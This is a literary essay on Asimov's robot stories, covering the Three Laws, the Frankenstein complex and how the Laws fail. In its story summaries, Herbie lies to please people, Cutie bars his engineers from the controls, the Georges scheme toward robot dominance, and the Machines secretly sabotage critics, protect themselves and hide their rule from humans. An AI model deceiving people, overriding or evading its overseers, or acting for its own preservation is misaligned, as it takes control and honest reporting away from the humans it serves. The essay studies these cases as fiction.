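# Asimov's The Complete Robot: the Three Laws of Robotics and the Frankenstein complex

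## What is The Complete Robot, and why did Asimov reject the fear of robots?

Isaac Asimov's *The Complete Robot*, which Doubleday published in April 1982, is a collection of 31 science-fiction stories about robots. Asimov (1920–1992) was an American biochemist and one of the most prolific science-fiction writers of his century. He wrote the stories, which total about 200,000 words, between 1939 and 1977. Many of his robots come from a fictional manufacturer, United States Robots and Mechanical Men Corporation, and have safeguards in their brains called the Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid them to hurt people. He meant these robots as a reply to an older plot in which an artificial creature destroys its maker.

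Most of the stories had appeared in books before, but they were spread across seven collections, and Doubleday suggested putting them into one. Asimov sorted them by kind of robot rather than by date. The first group has robots that look nothing like people (a dog, some cars, a box), and the next groups cover immobile computers, metal robots and humanoid robots. The four stories after that follow Powell and Donovan, two engineers who test robots in the field, and the next ten follow Susan Calvin, the company's robopsychologist, who works out why robots act as they do. The book ends with two long late stories under the title "Two Climaxes". Because of this order, "Robbie", the first robot story Asimov wrote, comes twelfth, and "Runaround", where he first set out all three laws, comes seventeenth.

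The collection includes all nine stories from *I, Robot*, Asimov's much better-known 1950 book, but omits the frame story, in which a young journalist interviews Calvin as she retires after some fifty years. Her memories connect the separate stories into a history of robotics. *The Complete Robot* does not include six other robot stories by Asimov, most of which he wrote later.

### The Three Laws and the positronic brain

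The laws, in order of rank, are these:

1. "A robot may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The second half is the inaction clause.
2. A robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless obeying would mean breaking the First Law.
3. A robot "must protect its own existence", so far as it can do this without breaking either of the laws above.

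When the laws conflict, the higher one takes priority. A robot must obey an order to walk into a furnace, because obedience outranks self-preservation, but it must refuse an order to push a person in, because human safety outranks obedience.

Asimov's earliest printed version of the Three Laws, in "Liar!" (May 1941), covered only the First Law and had no clause against allowing harm through inaction. As reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics*, it banned injuring a human being, "even when such injury is directly ordered by another human". All three laws appeared in "Runaround" in March 1942. Asimov credited them to John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, who had listed them for him in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell disagreed because he felt that the early robot stories already implied all three, according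 to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*. In the novelist Greg Bear's account, Campbell gave Asimov the rules ready-made. The inaction clause also has a literary source, Arthur Hugh Clough's "The Latest Decalogue", a Victorian satirical poem in which the commandment against killing comes with permission not to try too hard to keep anyone alive.

The laws are in the positronic brain, the fictional organ that does a robot's thinking. SF Encyclopedia's *Positronic Robots* points out that positrons are an odd building material, since a positron is the antimatter counterpart of the electron and reacts catastrophically with ordinary matter. Asimov wanted a word that sounded new and scientific, and World Wide Words, a site on the history of English, notes that he was the first to call the idea nonsense. The stories depend only on engineers designing the brain down to the last pathway. The laws are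 part of that design, and in "Little Lost Robot" the company's mathematician says that removing the First Law would leave the brain's equations without a real solution.

### Menace, pathos and engineers

In his introduction, Asimov divides the robot stories he had read by his late teens into two classes. He calls the larger class Robot-as-Menace, a mixture of "clank-clank", "aarghh" and things that man was not meant to know. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which gave robots their name, had set the pattern. Its artificial workers kill their creators and then everybody else but one. According to Aberystwyth University's account of technophobia, fictional robots continued to turn against their makers over the next two decades. Asimov came to find such stories unbearable. The smaller class, Robot-as-Pathos, charmed him. In these stories, people mistreat lovable robots. He mentions two examples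 from late 1938, Eando Binder's "I, Robot", about a saintly robot called Adam Link, and Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", about a robot who makes a perfect wife.

On 10 June 1939 Asimov started writing a Pathos story of his own. "Robbie" is about a mute robot nursemaid and a little girl, Gloria. Her mother distrusts the robot and nags her husband into sending it back to the factory. Gloria misses Robbie so much that her father arranges a factory tour where the two can meet again. When she sees Robbie, she runs toward him in front of a moving vehicle, and he pulls her clear. Campbell rejected the story as too similar to "Helen O'Loy", and another magazine published it in 1940 as "Strange Playfellow", a title Asimov hated.

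It is a sentimental story, as he had planned, but he recalls that while writing it he got "the dim vision of a robot as neither Menace nor Pathos". He began to think of robots as "industrial products built by matter-of-fact engineers". The engineers would put in safety features so that the robots would not be menaces, and would design each robot for a job, so the stories need not involve pathos either.

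Hindsight may have shaped Asimov's account, since he was describing in 1982 a thought he had had at nineteen, and the mention of the First Law now in "Robbie" dates from a revision for *I, Robot*. Still, the magazine version partly supports him. In it, Gloria's father defends Robbie by saying that the makers built him only to be a child's companion: "He just can't help being faithful and loving and kind." Robbie is already good because he was built that way, though no law expresses the idea. Asimov made the same point in a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, calling his robots "sympathetic because they couldn't help it".

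By 1982, Asimov could also point to robots in real factories. Joseph Engelberger, whose firm Unimation had installed perhaps a third of the world's industrial robots, traced his interest in them to reading Asimov as a student in the 1940s. Asimov was delighted, and remarked that these were machines for specific jobs "with safety features built in", much as he had imagined. He also claimed that the word "robotics" first appeared in his story "Runaround", but the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates the word to 1941, a year before that story.

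### The Frankenstein complex

Asimov called the attitude behind the menace stories the Frankenstein complex. The phrase does not appear in the opening introduction of 1982, but his characters use it. In essays he defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots", a definition that Aberystwyth University quotes, and he extended it to computers.

SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* dates the term "Frankenstein complex" to "Little Lost Robot", from March 1947. In the story, Peter Bogert, the company mathematician, accuses Susan Calvin of having the complex, which is surprising because she knows more about robots than anyone alive. She has just learned that the company secretly made some robots with a weakened First Law. She argues that living things resent domination, especially by an inferior, and that robots are physically, and to some extent mentally, superior to people. Only the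 First Law keeps a robot obedient, she says, and without it the robot would kill the first person who gave it an order. Bogert replies that her complex has "a certain justification", which is why the First Law exists. They agree that a robot with no First Law would be deadly, but disagree about whether the weakened law is still strong enough. On this account, the public's fear of robots is irrational only as long as the First Law works.

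Bogert uses the phrase again in "Feminine Intuition" (1969), where the fear has become a sales problem. Calvin's successor, Clinton Madarian, wants a robot whose brain is open to chance at every level below the Three Laws, so that it can have hunches. A director objects that no ordinary person will trust the Laws after hearing the word "uncontrolled". The company therefore calls the robot intuitive, gives it a woman's name, Jane, and counts on the public to assume that a female robot cannot be clever. When the fifth Jane steps out of her crate at a research laboratory in Flagstaff, the scientists back away from her, though they of all people should understand the Laws. They relax once she greets them in a pleasant contralto. She goes on to name three stars likely to have habitable planets, a meteorite destroys the plane that is bringing her home, and Bogert mourns the best chance the firm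 ever had of "overcoming the damned Frankenstein complex". (Calvin, by now nearly eighty, recovers the answer from a truck driver whom nobody had thought to ask.)

It is hard to read this as a simple tale of foolish fear. A voice, rather than the safeguards, calms people in Flagstaff. The firm has also illegally moved an active experimental robot through a public airport in a crate, so the public would have had good reason for suspicion. Nor did Asimov expect knowledge to cure the fear. In a passage from the later collection *Robot Visions*, which Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov's Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary* quotes, he allows that people may know all about the Three Laws and still keep "an ineradicable fear and distrust" of robots.

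Whether real people have such a complex is a subject of endless debate, according to the roboticist Robin Murphy in Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), though some researchers take the idea seriously enough to have designed a questionnaire to measure it.

Not every enemy of robots in the book suffers from the Frankenstein complex. In "Galley Slave", a sociologist, Simon Ninheimer, tries to ruin the company by framing a robot proofreader. When Calvin asks him why, he says that a book should take shape in its writer's hands, and that machines will end by leaving scholars only "the barren decisions concerning what orders to give the robot next". He doesn't mention robots rising up. Calvin answers that typewriters and printing presses also took away some of the handwork. She tries to feel no sympathy for him but does not quite succeed. Ninheimer has reasons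 for his fear, and the First Law's ban on injuring humans does not obviously address them.

### Robots as tools

Asimov made his fullest case against the menace plot in the introduction to an earlier collection, *The Rest of the Robots* (1964). The University of Michigan reproduces his complaint about a "dull hundred-times-told tale" in which, over and over, "robots were created and destroyed their creator". SF Encyclopedia finds the complaint "a trifle disingenuous", because Binder and others had written about good robots before him, as he freely admits in 1982. The argument he built on it does not depend on his having been first. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

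1. Knowledge is dangerous, but giving it up would mean going back to the ape.
2. People who make dangerous things build protection into them. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves.
3. A robot is one more artifact, and making one is no more of a sacrilege than making a pressure cooker.
4. So robots will have protection built in too, and there is no good reason to dread them.

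Asimov used the Faust legend to reject the fear of robots, writing that "Faust does not have to be defeated". He later said that the Three Laws describe any decent tool, which should be safe to use, do its job, and last.

The argument is a good reply to the idea that a robot must turn on its maker because making it was a sin. It is a weaker reason for confidence in robots, because steps 2 and 3 show at most that there will be a safeguard, while step 4 requires the safeguard to be effective. A knife's hilt protects the person holding the knife, but not anyone else the blade might cut. A hilt also works without understanding anything, whereas a robot under the First Law has to judge what harm is and whether it is about to happen.

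The science-fiction novelist Robert J. Sawyer disputes step 2 in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (1991). He argues that developing AI is a business, and businesses do not begin with safeguards. His examples are the tobacco, car and nuclear power industries, which resisted the protections outsiders tried to impose and never accepted an absolute rule against harming people. The military also pays for much of the research, and it wants machines that can hurt the other side. Sawyer adds that taking away somebody's job is surely harm in Asimov's sense, so a robot under the Three Laws could not replace a worker, though real robots do so all the time.

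A defender of Asimov could reply that cars did end up with safety equipment. A version of step 2 would then still hold, but a less comforting one, in which makers add protection late and because somebody forces them to. Asimov may have known this. In the 1980 essay that Inside Science quotes, he describes the standards a machine "should" meet in a "right-thinking technological society", which is a claim about how engineers ought to behave. He also once wrote that the Three Laws are the only way for rational people to deal with robots, but added, sadly, that people are not always rational.

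Another objection concerns the book that gave the complex its name. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature turns on its maker because he rejects it, not because it is evil or because the knowledge was forbidden. Victor Frankenstein runs away as soon as it opens its eyes. It learns to speak and read alone, finds him, and asks for a place among human beings. He agrees instead to make it a companion, then loses his nerve and tears her apart while the creature watches. It kills his friend and his bride only after that. Aberystwyth University describes the novel as a story about responsibility, in which makers give no thought to what they have made until it is too late. Shelley also wrote that any attempt to mock the Creator's work would be "supremely frightful", which gives Asimov's reading some support, but the plot he was tired of owes more to the films than to the novel.

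Binder had seen this before Asimov. His robot Adam Link, jailed after the police have shot his dog, finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and realises why everyone treats him so badly. Robohub presents Asimov's term "Frankenstein complex" as a response to those stories. If *Frankenstein* is read as a story about responsibility, Shelley and Asimov agree about a lot, since both hold the maker answerable. They differ over when the maker's duty ends. Asimov's engineers fulfil most of it in the factory, before the robot is switched on. Victor's failure begins after his creature is alive, and no built-in safeguard, such as a hilt or a safety valve, would have made up for it.

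### Where Asimov broke his own rule

"Sally" (1953), the second story in the book, comes close to Shelley's plot. Jake Folkers looks after 51 retired cars with positronic brains, and a crook named Gellhorn wants to steal the brains and resell them. Gellhorn travels in a bus he wired himself with solder, tape and clamps. Jake sees the connections and says it must be hell for the bus. Jake's cars hunt Gellhorn's men through the night for sport but don't kill them. The bus then throws Jake out and drives off with Gellhorn inside, and the next day Gellhorn is dead. At the end, Jake wonders what will happen if the millions of other cars on the road begin to think of themselves as slaves. Asimov concedes in his note to the group that the story has no trace of the Three Laws and "more than a hint of Robot-as-Menace", but he cheerfully defends himself by asking, "Who's there to stop me?"

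In his more serious note to "Two Climaxes", Asimov says he tried to see where robotics would finally lead and came full circle, with one story of each of the old kinds. "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) is the Pathos story, and he thought it the best robot story he ever wrote. Andrew Martin is a robot who wants the law to recognise him as a man. He has acquired an organic body and invented artificial organs that keep many people alive. His lawyers skilfully lose a case that establishes that a person with artificial parts is still human, so his positronic brain is the only remaining obstacle. Chee Li-hsing, the legislator on his side, tells him they have won over everyone open to reason and that the majority "cannot be moved from their emotional antipathies". Andrew decides that people can tolerate an immortal machine but never an immortal human being, so he has a surgeon alter his brain to make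 it slowly run down. He is already dying when the World President declares him a man on the two-hundredth anniversary of his construction.

The unreasoning fear of robots is plainest in the book in "The Bicentennial Man", where two centuries of harmlessness have done almost nothing to remove it. The story is also hard to reconcile with what Asimov thought while writing "Robbie", that a robot made by engineers for a job would leave no room for pathos. The other closing story, "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), raises a harder problem for the argument that robots are tools. Asimov calls it "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story", and says in the same sentence that he kept strictly to the Three Laws.

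## How do the Three Laws go wrong in the stories?

Asimov could write a menace story without breaking the Three Laws because the laws don't specify how to weigh an order against a danger, what counts as harm, or how to recognise a human being. These gaps cause the trouble in "Runaround", "Liar!" and "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" respectively. In "Little Lost Robot", people cause the trouble by removing a clause from the First Law.

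### "Runaround": an order and a danger in balance

The engineers Powell and Donovan have been on Mercury for only twelve hours, on an expedition that the frame story of *I, Robot* dates to 2015. The photocell banks that protect their station from the Sun are failing, and the men need a kilogram of selenium to repair them. Donovan has sent their one modern robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy is still out there. In the two hours Donovan has tracked him, he has circled the pool four times. The men ride out on two clumsy old robots and find Speedy lurching about like a drunk and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. When they call him, he runs off.

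The written laws don't allow for this. They rank obedience above self-preservation, so any order, however mild, should override any danger to the robot, and Speedy should go to the pool even if it destroys him.

Powell explains that each law sets up a potential in the positronic brain, a push toward or away from an action, and that its strength depends on the situation. Normally an order produces a stronger potential than a danger to the robot does, so the robot behaves as if the laws were ranked. But the company strengthened the Third Law in Speedy's model, because he is "as expensive as a battleship", and Donovan weakened the potential from the order by giving it casually. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron, so the danger grows as Speedy gets closer. At a certain distance the two potentials are equal.

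Asimov gives no figures, but suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 100/r², where r is his distance from the pool.

- At r = 10, the danger pushes with 100/100 = 1. The order is stronger, so he moves closer.
- At r = 2, the danger pushes with 100/4 = 25, so he backs away.
- At r = 5, the danger pushes with 100/25 = 4, which exactly matches the order.

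He returns to r = 5 from either side. The balance fixes his distance from the pool but not his direction, so he moves around it in a circle.

The men can't get a firmer order through to Speedy, because in this state he thinks they are playing games, so Donovan suggests increasing the danger instead. Their old robots throw jars of oxalic acid onto the ground behind Speedy. The acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated. If this makes the danger four times as strong, the order and the danger balance at r = 10, where 4 = 400/r². Speedy moves away from the pool and briefly seems free. Then the gas drifts off, the danger falls back to 100/r², and he returns to his old circle.

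Strengthening the order would also only move the balance point. With an order of strength 25 and the original danger, 25 = 100/r² gives r = 2, which is closer to the selenium but still short of it. Powell realises that by working on these two laws "we can only change the position of balance". The formula exaggerates the problem, because 100/r² grows without limit near the pool, so no order could bring Speedy all the way in. A real gas would have a maximum concentration, and an order strong enough to outweigh the danger there would succeed, which is presumably how other robots obey dangerous orders.

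Powell solves this by bringing in the First Law. He walks into the sunlight until he is too far from the shade to get back by himself, and calls out that he is dying. This adds a pull toward Powell that doesn't depend on Speedy's distance from the pool and is far stronger than the other two. If it had a strength of 1,000, the order could hold Speedy back with a strength of at most 4. Even so, Speedy takes one step, stops and quotes *Iolanthe*. The old robot that Powell rode out on also comes to rescue him, although he orders it to stop and its makers built it not to move without a rider. Speedy, suddenly sober and very confused, reaches Powell first and carries him to the shade.

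Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool, with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and Speedy returns in forty-two minutes. Donovan changed both the pool and the order, so it isn't clear which change mattered. He could probably have avoided the episode by explaining at the start that two men would die without the selenium, because the First Law would then have reinforced the order.

### "Liar!": what counts as harm

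The robot Herbie can read minds because of a manufacturing fault that nobody can trace. Susan Calvin is secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe. Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her, and that the pretty blonde woman who once visited him at the plant was his cousin. Peter Bogert, the mathematician, wants to replace Alfred Lanning as director. Herbie tells him that Lanning has already resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. None of this is true. Calvin starts wearing make-up, and Bogert starts insulting Lanning. Then Ashe tells Calvin that he is going to marry the woman who visited him.

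Once Calvin understands what has happened, she gets Bogert to recite the First Law and asks him, "But what kind of harm?" Any kind, he says. She asks whether that includes hurt feelings, a deflated ego and the loss of one's hopes. An ordinary robot can't perceive such injuries, so nobody had needed to decide whether the law covered them. Herbie perceives them directly, and tells people what they want to hear. (AI researchers call a similar habit in language models sycophancy.)

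Herbie's lies in "Liar!" do more damage than the truth probably would have. He seems to count only the pain his next sentence will cause. The First Law contains nothing about the timing or amount of harm, so it doesn't require him to accept a small hurt now to prevent a larger one later. When Calvin comes to him in shock after Ashe's news, he lies again and tells her she is dreaming.

This policy also depends on Herbie seeing people one at a time. When Bogert and Lanning arrive together and ask whether Lanning has resigned, any answer would hurt one of them, so Herbie says nothing. Calvin then finds a question where silence would hurt too. Herbie knows what went wrong in his own assembly, which the two men have failed to work out. Telling them would wound their pride because a machine had solved the problem, but not telling them would keep back something they badly want. Lanning offers to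 leave the room while Herbie tells Calvin, but Herbie replies that the men would still know who had supplied the answer. Calvin walks toward Herbie, repeating both sides of the dilemma until he screams and collapses. She says he is "not dead" but "merely insane".

Unlike Speedy, Herbie is caught between two demands of the same law, and no higher law can settle the conflict. He would injure the men by speaking, but staying silent would let them come to harm through inaction. The inaction clause, which the 1941 magazine version lacked, strengthens this conflict. Asimov used the idea again in "Escape!", where a rival company's computer breaks down while working on interstellar travel. Lanning guesses that every solution it could find involved injuring people, while its owners urgently demanded an answer, so it could neither answer nor refuse.

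The characters in "Liar!" never find a better definition of harm. Calvin deliberately destroys Herbie out of humiliation, so nobody learns what made him telepathic. Lanning is horrified, but concludes that a thinking robot of this type is worthless anyway.

### "Little Lost Robot": a clause removed

Technicians at Hyper Base, a government research station among the asteroids, sometimes had to work briefly in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them. Their robots kept rushing in to drag them out. If the radiation was very weak, the robot succeeded and the work stopped, but slightly stronger radiation destroyed the robot's brain. When the staff explained that a person could stay there safely for half an hour, the robots answered that he might forget and stay for an hour. Strict orders to keep out didn't work either, because the First Law outranks obedience.

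The government therefore pressed the company to supply a few robots of the NS-2 model, known as Nestors, without the inaction clause. Their First Law says only that no robot may harm a human being. It was a practical answer to a real nuisance, and Bogert challenges Calvin to name one way in which such a robot could hurt anyone. She describes a robot with a heavy weight:

1. The robot drops the weight above a person, knowing that it is fast and strong enough to catch it in time. So far, it has done no harm.
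2. As the weight falls, only gravity is acting on it. The robot is no longer doing anything to the person.
3. The robot changes its mind and lets the weight land. It has allowed harm through inaction, which the shortened law permits.

The full First Law would require the robot to catch the weight at step 3. Bogert calls the example "an awful stretch of imagination", and he is partly right. A robot that meant from the start to let the weight land would be attacking the person at step 1, which even the shortened law forbids, so Calvin's example works only if the robot changes its mind halfway. The shortened law still has a serious weakness, because the person's safety depends on the robot keeping to its plan.

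Calvin and Bogert have come to the base because a robot is missing. Gerald Black, a physicist, lost his temper with Nestor 10, one of the modified robots, swore at him and told him to go lose himself. Nestor 10 obeyed by hiding among 62 ordinary NS-2s on a cargo ship. To keep the modification secret, the company gives no NS-2 a serial number, so all 63 robots look the same, and each denies being Nestor 10. Calvin interviews them for five hours without finding any difference. She wants to destroy them all, but Bogert refuses because they cost $30,000 each.

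Susan Calvin first tests for the clause missing from Nestor 10's First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A weight falls toward a man in a chair, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The ordinary robots have to jump forward to save him, but Nestor 10 can stay seated. All 63 robots jump in each of ten trials. Nestor 10 is copying the others, and his speed doesn't give him away because a robot's voluntary actions are about as fast as its forced ones.

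Calvin next tries to make it impossible for Nestor 10 to copy the other robots. She has electric cables laid between the robots and the man, and warns the robots that touching the cables will kill them, although a hidden switch will cut the current. The ordinary robots should still run forward, because they must put a human life before their own. Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue anyone, so self-preservation should keep him in his seat.

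This time none of the robots moves. The night before, one of them had pointed out to the others that if they died on the way they couldn't save the man, and wouldn't be there to save somebody else later. Calvin concludes that it was Nestor 10. His argument is good, and it appeals to the law he lacks. It is a little hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which the robots kept jumping after they must have known that the man was safe. Perhaps potentials explain the difference, since jumping was no danger to them then, whereas the cables gave them a strong reason to stay put once rescue looked hopeless.

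Calvin asks to have the robots separated, but the general in charge refuses, so she stops testing the First Law and looks for another difference between Nestor 10 and the rest. Ordinary NS-2s can detect radiation but can't tell one kind from another, which Nestor 10 has learned to do at the base. Bogert tells each robot separately that gamma rays between it and the person in the chair will kill it instantly, and his helpers keep the robots from talking afterwards. Calvin takes the chair herself. The radiation is harmless infrared, but the 62 ordinary robots believe they would die without saving her, and by Nestor 10's own argument they stay where they are. Nestor 10 recognises the infrared, expects every robot to jump up, and takes two steps before he remembers that the others can't recognise it.

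He then comes toward Calvin, muttering that no one must find him, and forces her to the ground. Black destroys him by flooding the area with gamma rays. Calvin thinks that he was trying to attack her and that what remained of the First Law was holding him back. If so, the law was still working, but only barely, and the incident casts doubt on Bogert's view that modified robots are safe. The base agrees to destroy the other modified robots and use only ordinary ones, which brings back the original problem with gamma rays.

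### "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him": who counts as human

By the time of this story the company has existed for two centuries, and the public still won't accept its robots on Earth. Keith Harriman, the director of research, thinks the critics have a point about the Second Law. Robots have worked mostly in space, among experts. On Earth they would also have to take orders from children, criminals and well-meaning people who don't understand what they are asking for. His new robots, the Georges, begin by obeying everybody and gradually learn to judge people by qualities such as intelligence, maturity and responsibility.

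The Georges must consider what kind of people they might harm as well as how many, which is a large change. Older robots went only by numbers when they had to choose between harming one person and harming five. In "Feminine Intuition", Calvin thinks of the truck driver because "To a robot, all men are truly equal".

The critics now object that a robot has no right to call anyone inferior. Harriman gives up and secretly asks George Ten for a solution. After talking it over with an earlier model, George Nine, George Ten proposes small robot animals with a few fixed responses, too simple to need the Three Laws. Harriman demonstrates a robot bird that catches fruit flies, and the government is delighted. The two Georges go into storage, where they carry on a whispered conversation that takes a month. Their reasoning runs as follows:

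1. The Second Law tells them to obey human beings. When orders conflict, they should obey the person most "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give one.
2. Two people may look alike though one is wise and the other foolish, so a robot should ignore shape and form when it judges them.
3. George Nine considers George Ten the fittest reasoning individual he has met, and George Ten thinks the same of him.
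4. Their brains can distinguish metal from flesh, but the need to ignore shape and form is stronger. They therefore count as human beings under the laws, and as better ones than the rest.
5. Under the First Law, when somebody has to suffer, the fittest should suffer least. Robots like them now come before people.

Neither robot wants to break the laws, and the wording hasn't changed, but they conclude that the laws require robots of their kind to dominate. George Ten proposed the robot animals with this in mind, because they will get people used to living with robots.

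The Georges' reasoning is weakest where it moves from ranking human beings to deciding who is one. Harriman wanted them to choose among people's orders, which assumes that they already know who the people are. A robot could understand human beings better than they understand themselves and still not be one. The mistake comes partly from the design, because the makers gave the need to ignore shape and form more weight than the difference between metal and flesh. No human being ever finds out about the mistake. Harriman briefly remembers that the idea for the animals came from George Ten, and angrily decides that a robot deserves no more credit than a slide rule.

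The meaning of "human being" also shifts within a single conversation in "The Bicentennial Man". Andrew asks a robot surgeon for the operation that will eventually kill him, and the surgeon refuses to harm him. Andrew replies that he is a robot too, so the First Law does not protect him. He then gives a firm order, and the surgeon obeys it as it would a human's, because Andrew looks so much like a man.

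### Four causes, four repairs

Speedy's problem was conflicting weights. A brain that followed the written ranking would have sent him to the pool, perhaps destroying an expensive robot, and the company had strengthened the Third Law to prevent that kind of loss. Strict ranking would not have helped Herbie, because his conflict was within the First Law. He needed a definition of harm. Defining it as bodily injury, the obvious choice, would have let him tell the truth, but it would also let a robot say anything, however cruel.

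Nestor 10 was dangerous because people had removed the inaction clause from its First Law. Restoring the clause removes that danger, but the robots go back to dragging technicians out of harmless radiation. The Georges went wrong because their definition of "human being" shifted, and a fixed definition would have stopped them at step 4. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats both "harm" and "human" as ambiguous, and quotes a later novel in which Asimov's robots define human beings as members of the species *Homo sapiens*. That definition would still have let the Georges prefer an expert's orders to a child's, so of the four repairs it seems to lose the least. Harriman didn't think of it. He believed that the Three Laws already set limits that George Ten could not cross, however unlike a human's his thinking became.

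## Why do obedient machines end up governing people in "The Evitable Conflict"?

The machines in "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950) set out to protect human beings and end up running the world. They know who the human beings are, unlike the Georges, who put themselves above people because their idea of a human being had shifted. Asimov had already tried out the idea of protective machines taking control in "Reason", on a small scale and as a comedy.

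### "Reason": a robot that does the job and won't take orders

Powell and Donovan, the engineers from "Runaround", are on a space station that beams solar energy to Earth, where they have just assembled QT-1, or Cutie, the first robot meant to run such a station alone. Cutie doesn't believe that they made him. He argues that no being can create another superior to itself, and he sees the men as flabby creatures who need food and fall into a coma every day. He reasons that his maker must be more powerful than he is, and concludes that it must be the Energy Converter, because everybody on the station serves it. He calls it the Master, and decides that Earth and its billions of people are a fable the Master supplied to comfort lesser minds.

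The other robots join Cutie's cult. After Donovan spits at part of the machinery, they bar both men from the control room, though Cutie promises them food and shelter for as long as they live. An electron storm is coming, and if the beam drifts by a hundredth of a millisecond of arc, it will burn hundreds of square miles of Earth. The men build another robot in front of Cutie to prove that humans make robots. He replies that they only assembled parts that the Master created. When the storm passes, the readings show that he held the beam to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. He says he merely kept the dials level, as the Master wished.

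Powell explains Cutie's disobedience by the ranking of the laws. Cutie can protect people best by keeping the beam steady, and he can do that better than the men, so the First Law makes him keep them out whatever they order, "whether he knows it or not". Powell stops caring what Cutie believes and proposes sending new QT robots to learn the cult from him before they take over other stations.

The ending is funny, but the plan is rather careless because Powell is generalising from one storm. Cutie keeps the dials level, which keeps people on Earth safe only as long as level dials mean a safe beam. If someone on Earth needed the beam off in an emergency, no one could persuade Cutie that there was anyone there to save. Powell trusts that the First Law still guides Cutie despite the robot's beliefs, but he has no way of testing that.

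### The errors in "The Evitable Conflict"

Four giant positronic computers called the Machines, one for each region of the world, plan the economy for 3.3 billion people. War, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines have no police to enforce their advice, but people follow it because it works. No human can check the advice in detail, because the Machines' brains are the result of ten steps of design in which mathematicians used each positronic brain to design a more complicated one.

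Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small faults. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin in China has laid off workers. None of this is serious, but the Machines should not make errors at all. Deseret News (2026), which opens a discussion of AI with the story, describes the Machines as "starting to glitch", and that is how it looks to Byerley. He considers three explanations:

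- **A fault in the Machines.** The company's director of research says that they correct themselves. When Byerley has a Machine asked about the steel, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."
- **False data.** Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern Region, says that a Machine rejects any figure that clashes with the rest of its information. If someone enters an average July temperature of 57°F for Iowa, it will not give an answer.
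- **Disobedience.** Byerley settles on this one. Several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men who resent being "the Machine's office-boy". He thinks they are ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines.

He plans to outlaw the Society and make applicants for executive and technical jobs swear that they don't belong to it. Susan Calvin tells him it won't work, because the Machines take disobedience into account. Suppose that a manager always makes a quarter more than his instructions call for. (The figures are not Asimov's.) When the world needs 100 tons, the Machine tells him to make 80, and he makes 100. If output is still wrong, the Machines must want it to be wrong. She explains why:

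1. The Machines work for everybody, so their First Law becomes "No Machine may harm humanity", or let it come to harm through inaction.
2. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and its likeliest future cause is the destruction of the Machines.
3. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves first, for humanity's sake.
4. The Society threatens them, so they arrange small failures that cost its members their influence.
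5. They may harm individuals only minimally, and only to save a greater number. Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant goes bankrupt, gets a lesser job in the plant that replaced it.
6. The truth would make people unhappy and hurt their pride, so the Machines keep it to themselves.

The Machines protect themselves under the First Law rather than the Third, so they would presumably have to refuse an order to destroy themselves.

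The minimal harm looks worse in the case of Francisco Villafranca, the engineer on the Mexican Canal. After a cave-in, he swore that the Machine had originally given him a different answer. Nobody believed him, and he resigned. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth, and a Machine ruined his reputation by giving him false figures and causing an accident that could have killed someone.

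Clarke reads the errors as "artificial stupidity", deliberate blunders that encourage people to think robots are fallible and to feel that humans still have a role. The story gives this reading little support. Calvin says the errors are meant to dislodge particular people, and most of them do hit members of the Society. Pretending to be fallible would also be risky for the Machines, since people might abandon them if they lost faith in them. Clarke is right that the Machines spare human feelings, but on Calvin's account they do so by keeping quiet.

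Calvin's theory doesn't explain everything either. The story doesn't connect any member of the Society with the layoffs at Tientsin, and Tientsin grows yeast, which doesn't need Vrasayana's iodine. The region's administrator attributes the layoffs instead to the difficulty of predicting which flavours of yeast people will want. Waste there has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of turnover to almost a tenth of one per cent, so the Machines may be making some ordinary mistakes as well. When Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing, she agrees, but says her guess rests on a lifetime's experience with robots.

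### Robots in office

Byerley may be a robot himself. In "Evidence" (1946) he is a lawyer running for mayor, and a political boss, Francis Quinn, claims nobody has ever seen him eat or sleep. Calvin says Byerley could prove himself human by breaking one of the Three Laws, but that keeping them would prove nothing. The laws resemble the principles of most ethical systems, so a person who keeps them "may simply be a very good man". At a rally, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, and Byerley knocks him down. Calvin declares him human and he wins the election. Afterwards she remarks that a robot can hit a man without breaking the First Law if the man is another robot. Byerley's disabled old teacher, who may be the real Stephen Byerley, had been away in the country long enough to build that second robot.

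"Evidence" never settles whether Byerley is a robot. In the frame story of *I, Robot*, Calvin says she thinks he was, and that he had his body atomized so that nobody could ever prove it. She also tells him that a robot would make the best possible official, incapable of tyranny or corruption, and that it would step down after a decent term because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had ruled them. The Machines stay in power and avoid causing the same hurt by not telling people that they rule.

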